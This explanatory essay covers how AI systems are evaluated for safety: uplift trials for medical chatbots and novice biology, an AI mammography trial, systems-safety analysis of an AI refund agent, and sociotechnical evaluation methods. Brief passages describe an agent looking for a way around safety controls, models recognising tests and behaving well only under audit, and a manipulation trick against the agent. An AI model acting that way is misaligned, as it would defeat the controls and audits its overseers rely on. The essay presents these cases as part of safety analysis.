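Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. By themselves, the models could already name a relevant condition in more than 90% of cases, so extra medical knowledge could not have raised that figure much. They were far worse at choosing the right response, and a better model might well give better advice there.

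The participants were also acting. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a short description can convey and has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The control group was acting too, so the acting doesn't explain why people with chatbots did no better than the control group.

A more serious problem is that the model, when tested alone, received text written by doctors that included every relevant symptom, and no patient provides a description like that. The scoring may also have raised the model's result, because an answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers. The fall from 94.7% to under 34.5% therefore probably exaggerates how much users lost through their own mistakes. The comparison with the control group is the stronger finding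 because it does not depend on the model's score when tested alone.

There is good evidence that a chatbot can recover some of the first loss by asking questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with symptoms of their own to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one, where accuracy meant including that diagnosis in the first five suggestions. The four interviewing versions had different amounts of freedom to choose their questions, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

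Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and did not measure what people believed or did after reading it. Their study therefore provides little evidence about the second loss, in which users saw the right answer and did not use it. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show uplift.

Other recent studies of newer products have not measured uplift either. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave written cases to a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies. OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold. That objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to written tests that a model passes. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories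 from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The result is encouraging, but it was obtained under doctors' supervision and without a comparison group.

### Novices and dangerous biology

Uplift also matters when the user may intend harm, such as a novice trying to make a biological weapon. A leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on one test of biological knowledge, but the test did not measure whether a novice could turn that knowledge into results.

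Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without guidance in a physical laboratory, on tasks representing skills that could be misused. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

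Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% and 12%. The trial was designed for rates at least that high, and with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74, a reduction, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The trial therefore suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these models and users.

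Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a manual task teaches more than reading about it. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

AI helped far more when novices worked only at a computer. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The share of correct answers rose by about 12 percentage points, or a little more than threefold. The headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds, which were roughly 17 to 83 with AI and 5 to 95 without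 it.

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's because the researchers randomly assigned only 47 of the participants to work with or without AI, while the other ten alternated between the two. The uplift also depended on the comparison. In one set of problems, both groups received the key scientific paper and AI added little, with scores of 53% for people with AI and 58% for those without.

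The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. On one set, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices scored 25%. This resembles the gap Bean and colleagues found, but here the lost performance makes the public safer. Testing a model alone can overstate how well a medical chatbot protects patients and, by the same mechanism, how much a model helps an attacker.

Developers still have reasons to be cautious about relying on users' limitations. Novices may learn to use models better, and a model that does the work as an agent depends less on the novice's skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Developers therefore can't apply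 the result from one kind of task to the other.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A trial in Sweden shows that a model can help when researchers plan how people will use it and test the model and its users together. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two methods of reading breast X-rays. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard. In the other group, software scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read images with a low or intermediate score, and two read images with a high score.

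| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI to help read mammograms found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. An earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in their reading workload, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

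The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in sensitivity suggests. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, because these include the ones that screening missed. That number was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference. The trial did meet its stated aim of showing that the new method was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity can also rise if radiologists find slow-growing cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening, and finding those earlier may help a patient less.

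AI support can affect radiologists differently in a test outside the clinic than in routine screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. Without AI, they found 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. With AI support, they found only 75% of the cancers. When doctors had first assessed the same examinations during routine screening, they had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The high proportion of cancers in the test had apparently made radiologists much quicker to suspect cancer, and software calibrated for ordinary screening made them less so. In the Swedish programme, where radiologists find roughly five or six cancers per 1,000 women, the same kind of support increased the share of cancers they found.

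The Swedish software had an easier task than the medical chatbots, because it received a standard image and did not have to question anyone. Its users were specialists who could judge its suggestions. The trial tested the software and the new division of labour together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A hospital that bought the same software but kept two readers for every image might get a different result.

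### When the model changes before the results arrive

The Swedish researchers enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, then waited about two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. The results came out in January 2026 and apply to version 1.7.0 of the software (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Bean and colleagues collected their data in only eight weeks but published 16 months later. Even an eight-week trial can be too slow to finish before new models come out. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models while Hong and colleagues' participants were in the laboratory, and the researchers added the new models, so the treatment changed partway through.

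A developer that needs an answer before a release can run a smaller trial. Reflection, an AI company, compared its new model with an existing one, Kimi K3, to see which gave novices more help with a written task on biological weapons. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the result as one input to its risk assessment, while acknowledging that the result was not statistically significant and that the study involved no laboratory work. The comparison is also narrower than the other trials because it measures only how much more the new model helps than an existing one. If both models helped novices a great deal, the difference could still be close to zero.

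Studies that compare work with and without AI are also becoming harder to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It began a larger trial that August, but many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The new data suggested that AI now saved time, but METR considered them too unreliable to say how much, since the missing people and tasks were probably the ones for which AI helped most. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot leave out.

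Trials of individual users also miss effects that appear only when many people use a system. Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbots made people seek more urgent care than the control group did. They still want health services to watch for such a shift, because even a small one could fill waiting rooms if millions of people asked a chatbot first.

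## How safety engineers analyse a whole system

A trial shows only how a model and its users perform under the conditions researchers choose. Engineers who build aircraft or nuclear plants can't wait for a trial to produce an accident, so they try to work out in advance how one could happen. Their discipline, systems safety, treats safety as a property of a whole system and its controls, not of its parts.

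### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that its software could shut down the descent engines. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that the sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. Although no part had failed, the software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

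A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The motion of ferries triggered the device, which stranded the rental cars on deck and delayed the whole ferry service until tow trucks arrived.

Engineers call safety an emergent property because it arises from the way parts interact. An aircraft's weight is not emergent, because it is just the sum of the weights of its parts. Traditional hazard analysis treats safety a little like weight, estimating how often each part will fail and combining the figures. This works if parts fail independently and behave in the system as they do when tested alone. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people often violate these assumptions. Even for hardware, the estimates can be badly wrong. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent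 once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

### Perrow, Vaughan and Leveson

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. If the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and faults spread too fast for anyone to intervene, small faults can combine into a disaster. Perrow called such accidents normal because the system's structure makes them possible. He also doubted that extra safety devices always help, since each one makes the system more complex.

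Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A rubber seal failed in cold weather. Some engineers had known of the risk and warned against launching. Vaughan attributed the disaster to the "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept a warning sign because nothing bad happened the last time they saw it. The same could happen in a benefits office if caseworkers read files less and less closely after months without a complaint.

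Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when controls fail to keep a system within safe limits. The controller, which may be a computer, a pilot, a manager or a regulator, gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on its picture of what is happening. On the Mars lander, that picture was wrong. Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow about added controls, provided that designers derive them from an explicit model of the system, but she prefers redesigning the system so that the danger never arises.

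### A refund agent, step by step

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The agent can refund up to £200 by itself. A member of staff approves larger refunds, and a finance manager sets the limit and can suspend the agent.

The analysts start with losses, which are outcomes unacceptable to someone with a stake in the system. Here, the shop could lose money, or customers might not get money they are owed. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard is that the shop pays a refund it does not owe. "The model misreads the refund policy" is only a possible cause of that hazard, and analysts who start from one cause may overlook others. The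 analysts reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the shop must pay only the refunds it owes. If the shop violates this constraint, a second one requires it to notice the wrong payment and prevent more.

Next they draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The agent sends commands to the payment system and relies on the order record and the customer's messages. The staff member reads the agent's summary before approving a large refund. The finance manager sees a weekly total.

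The analysts then go through each command and look for unsafe control actions, which can take four forms:

- **Not given:** the agent withholds a refund that the shop owes.
- **Given when it should not be:** the agent refunds an order that the shop has already refunded.
- **Badly timed:** the agent pays before the warehouse has checked the returned parcel.
- **Ended too soon or continued too long:** the manager suspends the agent but lets it restart before anyone has fixed the fault.

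Finally, they write causal scenarios to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the order record takes ten minutes to show a new refund. Five minutes after receiving a refund, a customer opens a new chat and says that no money has arrived. The agent checks the record, finds no refund and pays again. If the shop pays 10,000 refunds a week, averaging £40, and 2% of refunded customers ask again within ten minutes, it loses £8,000 a week. The agent's decision was reasonable given the record, and the payment system carried out a valid command.

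| Scenario | Would a model test find it? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model misapplies the policy on sale goods | Yes, with a few written cases | Correct the model |
| A customer falsely says that a manager approved the refund, and the model accepts it | Yes, if testers try such tricks | Correct the model and check approvals in the shop's own records |
| The agent pays twice because the record is out of date | No, because the second refund looks correct given the record | Make the payment system reject duplicates |
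| The member of staff trusts the agent's summary and approves almost everything | No, because the test leaves out the reviewer | Show the order history before the summary |
| Customers share a successful trick, and the manager finds out six days later | It might find the trick, but not the delay | Send daily alerts and cap total payments |

Model tests are still necessary, because STPA does not estimate how often the model will misread the policy. Leveson and Thomas suggest using the scenarios to design tests, so the shop could test the agent with an out-of-date record. But the payment system can stop duplicate refunds whichever model the shop uses.

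In the comparisons Leveson and Thomas cite, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and a longer list of scenarios does not prove that a company will have fewer accidents. Different analysts working from the same sources would also plausibly identify different hazards, according to Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*.

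### What safety engineers see in AI accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) helped set the agenda for technical research by describing five problems in preventing accidents with machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of them with real cases. One is safe exploration, or how to avoid harm while a system is still learning. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check recordings of their operators but rarely did, and American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the Autopilot system but had come to rely on it too much. The car monitored the steering wheel, but this had not kept the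 driver engaged.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem in both cases was how people used the safeguards, not whether the safeguards worked. The companies were still developing these systems and had reason to expect recognition errors, so the human backup was very important. Better recognition might still have prevented either crash. The cases show that a technical account is incomplete, but not that better supervision would have helped more than technical work.

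Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when good feedback is scarce or expensive. Their example is a cancer advice tool built on IBM's Watson, in which a Houston cancer centre invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law barred access to patient records, so the tool relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. The guidelines substituted for clinical experience, much as cost substituted for illness in the health programme.

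Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* applies Leveson's ideas to general-purpose AI. Dobbe argues that a reliable model is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Accurate face recognition can help someone persecute a minority, while pilots fly safely with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong because they can fall back on live measurements and training. He also borrows Leveson's "curse of flexibility", the idea that software has so few physical limits that developers keep adding to it until nobody fully understands what it should do. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical settings need simpler models.

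He is right that nobody can declare a model safe for every use. But his forecasting example suggests that if pilots can work safely with an unreliable forecast, a hospital might work safely with an unreliable general-purpose model, provided the task is narrow and someone can catch the errors in time.

### Lessons from disasters and from incident counts

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use earlier disasters to draw six lessons that they think AI companies have failed to learn. The title is adapted from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety. AUC is the accuracy measure that Epic reported for its sepsis model.

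| Lesson | Earlier example | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Challenger | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Companies release new models in quick succession |
| Organisations suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
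| Safe parts do not guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Designers pass responsibility to operators | Uber's fatal crash | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. Staff responded by changing the assumptions in the risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call the operator a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the wider system.

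These examples show how disasters can develop, but not how likely they are. Many companies rush their work or discourage bad news without causing a catastrophe, and the paper does not compare them with the ones that did. It does describe one practice that works, the "error budget" used by large internet companies. They agree on how much failure, such as downtime, to allow a service, and delay new features when it exceeds that amount. Managers accept the delay partly because outages hurt their own business. Kroll and colleagues think regulators may have to apply pressure when a company has no such interest in preventing the harm.

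Incident counts can show whether the same pattern appears outside a few famous disasters. In Jiao and colleagues' study of child-related incidents, deployment failures outnumbered model failures by about four to one. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from an OECD monitor and the rest from two other public databases. After a pilot, two researchers coded the remaining incidents separately and settled disagreements by discussion. On a sample of 150, their agreement about the type of failure scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually want more than 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions.

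The most common type of failure, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms". For example, Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as a deployment failure, but another researcher could blame the model that wrote the replies. If half of the 398 incidents were reclassified as model failures, the share of model failures would double from 15% to 30%, but deployment would still be the largest category at 44%.

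One case shows why checking individual replies may not be enough. A 14-year-old boy talked to a Character.AI companion for months before he died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can become harmful even if no single reply breaks a safety rule. They also say the product had no procedure for directing users who showed signs of self-harm to crisis support. In Leveson's terms, the control structure lacked the feedback and the action the situation required.

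### Making the case that a system is safe

In several industries, a company has to turn its safety analysis into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and AI developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases in alignment research mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. In older industries, engineers start the case during design and continue it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and its final tests are only part of the evidence.

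A safety case made for the refund agent at release might include evidence that it paid no wrong refunds in 5,000 test chats. A fuller case would also cover why the agent can pay £200 without approval, who reviews that limit when the supplier changes the model, and what would make the shop switch the agent off.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some alignment researchers discuss development and monitoring, though usually briefly. Their example covers deceptive models and AI help with weapons of mass destruction, but it uses placeholders such as "X%" instead of test results. It shows how a developer could organise a better argument, but not whether the evidence would be strong enough. They also expect many older quantitative methods to struggle with advanced AI.

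### Does AI need new safety concepts?

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that researchers must reinvent safety. The study by Carlucci and colleagues partly supports their position. Carlucci's team used public documents to analyse a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software, and STPA worked in its standard form. With it they found, for example, that an order to stop the agent could come too late if monitoring or approval was slow. Using another method, they found that published safety frameworks name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. They have not confirmed that these problems occur in real companies. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analysis, and found hazards such as unrecorded model calls, which no test of the model would reveal.

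Other methods needed changes. One that Carlucci and colleagues used, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks for accidents that build up from ordinary variations in work. It assumes machines vary little, which is untrue of AI agents, and that nobody is deliberately working against the controls. *RL-STPA* (2026) says analysts must reinterpret the steps of STPA for systems that learn their behaviour through trial and error. Kroll and colleagues themselves leave open whether Leveson's model needs changes for systems that learn from examples. Their evidence therefore supports starting from existing concepts but does not show that they are enough.

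One argument for new concepts is that engineers can check ordinary software against a written specification, but no document fully describes what a general-purpose model should do. A defender of the older methods can point out that the Mars lander met its specification and still crashed. STPA also doesn't need a complete specification of the model, because analysts can place limits on the surrounding system, such as the block on duplicate refunds. This answer works well for an agent with a few known commands. It is weaker for an agent that can write and run its own code, because STPA works through a list of control actions and no list could cover everything that agent might do. Analysts can group the actions into broad types, but they may then miss dangerous details.

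An agent may also pursue goals that its developer did not intend. Suppose the shop rewards its agent for satisfied customers and blocks duplicate refunds, and the agent starts sending gift vouchers instead. Unlike a broken valve, an agent pursuing a goal might look for a way around a safety device, so several safeguards that seem independent could fail together. Kroll and colleagues do not answer this objection, because they set aside questions about risk "from AI" itself and about hypothetical future systems.

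Employees have no complete specification either, and they have goals of their own, so companies divide duties, restrict access and audit accounts. The same measures can limit an AI agent, but they are only a partial answer. Copies of one model probably share exactly the same weakness, which is unlikely among a hundred clerks. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour during an audit is weaker evidence than it is for ordinary machinery.

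To show that existing concepts are enough, safety engineers would need to analyse real agents, record the hazards in advance and find that later incidents were on their list, including cases where an agent got around a control. Separate teams would also need to identify broadly the same hazards. Those who want new concepts would need to find an incident that existing methods could not have represented, even with the measures companies use against dishonest employees, and show that their concept leads to a control that would have prevented that incident. Developers hold most of the operational records that either side would need.

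## How a sociotechnical evaluation of an AI system is done

A hazard analysis can show how an AI system might cause harm, but evaluators still have to measure whether it does. In 2023 Weidinger and colleagues applied Leveson's ideas to that task in a three-layer framework. At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. At the human interaction layer, they study the people who use the system or are otherwise exposed to it, such as workers who label disturbing outputs. At the systemic impact layer, they study the institutions, markets or natural environment around a widely used system.

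The layers need not be evaluated in order. Economists can study the effects of a comparable technology before a developer has trained the system, and the developer can keep testing outputs long after release. One exercise can also provide evidence about two layers. A red team that gets a model to help with fraud learns something about the model's capabilities. If the team also records how much time and skill this took, it learns how easily a real fraudster could do the same.

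### One risk at three layers

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. The table summarises how evaluators could study it.

| | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the system produce false but believable content? | Do people believe it or act on it? | Does it spread widely or weaken trust in reliable sources? |
| Method | Benchmarks and human fact-checking | Experiments and user studies | Population surveys, media samples and comparisons between places |
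| Measure | Share of statements that are false or unsupported | Change in beliefs or behaviour | Level of public trust, and share of false synthetic content in what people see |
| Who could run it | The developer, with independent auditors | The company that builds the product | Governments and civil society groups, ideally with companies' usage data |

A capability test might use TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. Other evaluators check whether a source supports each statement, but this can reward a model for citing a bad source. Falsehood is also an imperfect guide to harm, since hardly anyone would believe a video of a cat scuba diving, while a genuine photograph with a false caption can mislead many people.

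An experiment can measure belief directly and reveal side effects of a safeguard. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by Pennycook and colleagues, who found that labelling some content as false can make people more likely to believe content without a label. A developer that checked only whether its labels were accurate would miss this effect.

Evaluators can forecast systemic effects before release but can measure them only once many people use the system. Allen and colleagues estimated how much fake news Americans encountered on phones, computers and television, and researchers could count synthetic content in a similar way. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

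A system can do better than another at one layer of evaluation and worse at the next. Suppose two news chatbots each answer a million questions a day. The first gives false answers 3% of the time and users believe half of them, which produces 15,000 false beliefs a day. The second gives false answers 2% of the time, but it writes so confidently that users believe 90% of them, which produces 18,000. The second chatbot has the better capability score but misleads users more often. The effect on society also depends on what the errors are about. Thousands of unrelated mistakes about film releases would do little damage, but giving thousands of voters the same wrong polling date could affect an election.

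### What evaluators had measured by 2023

Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. They found few or none for several kinds of harm, including privacy breaches, manipulation of users and economic damage. Evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. About three quarters of the evaluations covered text, only four covered audio, and none covered video.

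Evaluations had large gaps even for the better-covered harms. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of harms such as stereotyping and toxic content, but 60 covered only text. About one in six dealt with links between gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes that nurses are women, while age, religion, disability and social class got much less attention. The team thinks this is partly because developers working to tight deadlines reuse existing tests. Early text benchmarks on gender and occupation seem to have influenced later tests of image generators.

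The survey was not based on a systematic search, and the number of tests in a category does not show how good they are. It is also three years old. The more recent review by Yu and colleagues supports part of the finding, since most of the tests it covered gave the model only a single message to answer. But that review covered only benchmarks, so it can't show whether user studies have become more common.

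### Whether the number measures the harm

Evaluators cannot observe bias or misinformation directly, so they have to rely on proxies. Social scientists have the same difficulty with concepts such as trust or poverty. They call a measure valid if it tracks the concept it is supposed to represent.

Some AI tests fail this requirement. One measured harmful stereotyping by how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words. Blodgett and colleagues found that some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could get a worse score for making a harmless association. Weidinger and colleagues recommend basing each measure on research or expert advice about the harm, documenting what it leaves out, and comparing it with other measures of the same thing. If two tests of bias rank the same models differently, they are probably measuring different kinds of bias, or at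 least one is measuring something other than bias.

Validity also limits what a developer can conclude from a good result. Answering 95% of test questions correctly is evidence of how a model will answer similar questions. Claiming that users will notice the wrong answers requires a study of users, and claiming that a newspaper will publish fewer errors requires the newspaper's record of corrections. The developer cannot assume that a safeguard that worked with one model, such as an instruction to show sources, will work with the next.

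A valid measure can also become invalid once developers train models to do well on it. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers. But the evaluator may not want to hand over the test, and the developer may not want to hand over the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt at a technical solution, a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for proprietary models more trustworthy.

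### How a developer tests for safety

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a narrower kind of test. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and reduces this to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" The input might be a request for help with self-harm, or an innocent question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer could injure someone.

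Anthropic gives more detailed advice in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for grants to study how AI affects users. It asks them to define a pass and a fail precisely, and to count needless refusals as failures along with harmful answers. They should also separate mild cases from severe ones, run each test several times, and check any automated grader against human experts. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 items for single-message tests and 100 for complex conversations.

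These numbers matter because failures are often rare. If a model fails 2% of the time, a test with 1,000 items will usually produce between 11 and 29 failures. A test with 100 items could easily produce none or five, so it can't reliably distinguish this model from one that fails half as often.

Fixed inputs let the evaluator give two models the same cases and attribute any consistent difference in the results to the models. A field study doesn't allow this. If complaints to the benefits office fall between March and April, the cause could be a new version of the chatbot, simpler housing rules, more experienced caseworkers or a different group of claimants. A fixed test also lets evaluators try dangerous requests without putting anyone at risk and repeat a rare case as often as they like.

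The disadvantage of a fixed test is that someone has to write the input and decide the right response from that input alone. The claimant who typed that she lived alone got the wrong decision on her housing support even though the system responded correctly to what she typed. To deal with part of this problem, Anthropic recommends realistic conversations in which the risk changes over time, regional variation in language, and testing the consumer product when the claim is about consumers. It also warns that simulated users may behave differently from real ones and recommends checking against real usage. A good fixed test therefore needs cases from fieldwork. Once a field study has found that people misread a question about who lives with them, a developer can easily test every new model on that misunderstanding.

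Some newer methods fall between the two. *Operational Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes testing pairs of cases that share the facts relevant to a rule but differ in one realistic condition. For example, an evaluator could give a model the same benefits claim with and without a note that the office is behind on its targets. If the model refuses the claim only when the note is included, the note is the likely cause.

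In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers took real conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the replies that showed misbehaviour. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, this gave useful estimates of how often the models misbehaved after release. For one of the four, the researchers made their predictions before seeing the outcome. The inputs are much more realistic than invented ones, but the users wrote their messages to the old model, so the method can't measure how they would have responded to the new one or what they would have done with its advice.

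### Faults that build up between components

A model usually reaches its users through several other components, often run by different companies. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call the way these components affect one another a "cascade". In their example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a service from another supplier classifies the case as a crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a reply suited to someone in crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about what was only a moment of stress.

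An audit of the language model would find little wrong, because the model responded appropriately to what it received. An audit of the whole application might show that it files too many reports, but not why. Neumann and Singh think most current audits are one of these two kinds. They also point out that each company sees and controls only its own components. The supplier of the crisis classifier may not know what the database adds, and the employer may not know how the classifier works, so it is hard to tell who should fix the fault.

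Neumann and Singh propose that auditors trace data as it passes between components and see how behaviour changes when the configuration does. In the example, an auditor could send the same message with the database disconnected. If the crisis warning disappears, the extra messages probably triggered it. The number of configurations to test grows quickly, because five components with three settings each can be combined in 243 ways. AI agents are even harder to test because they may choose their tools anew for each task. Neumann and Singh base their case on examples and a review of existing audits, and do not measure how often such cascades cause harm. Their proposal is most persuasive when an application audit has already found a problem that nobody can explain.

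Outside auditors may not know which model they are testing. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, another 2026 conference paper, found that public documents do not consistently identify the version a developer evaluated, the version users get, or the changes that would prompt a new evaluation. In the paper's tests, behaviour varied with the language, the service used to reach the model, and the date. The tests could not show whether the model, a filter or something else had changed. Developers could solve much of this problem with little effort by publishing version numbers with their test results.

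### Cost and time

Weidinger and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and practicality. An automated benchmark is quick to repeat but covers few of the circumstances that matter. A researcher who spends months in a hospital can learn a lot about how its staff use a system, but may learn little about other hospitals. Trials with users can also be slow, as Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots showed.

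A developer can change a design most easily at the start, when it knows least about the effects, so delaying evaluation makes problems harder to fix. Weidinger and colleagues suggest evaluating repeatedly with several methods, so that quick tests inform early decisions and slower studies correct them. For a general-purpose model with no settled use, a developer can map the steps people might take in a few high-risk applications and test those first. It can also release a product in stages and watch what happens.

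A small pilot can correctly measure how much a system helps its first users and still mislead evaluators about what will happen when everyone uses it. Suppose a chatbot helps 100 jobseekers write better applications, and more of them get interviews. If every jobseeker then uses it, employers will have the same number of interviews to offer, so much of the advantage will disappear.

### Who gets to see the data

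The company that runs a product has the best records of how people use it, and outsiders usually can't see them. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, so evaluators need to know, for instance, whether monitoring covers every use of a model inside the company. This is a sociotechnical argument from an organisation on the capability-focused side, though Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it has been preparing to do this work.

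Outside evaluators' access has varied widely. METR's staff reviewed part of a Risk Report that Anthropic had written in August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they relied solely on Anthropic's report and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic neither vetoed the review nor removed anything from it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR would now have access similar to an employee's. The company can require limited redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic's reason for using outside evaluators is that it can't publish safety-relevant information that is commercially sensitive or could help people do harm.
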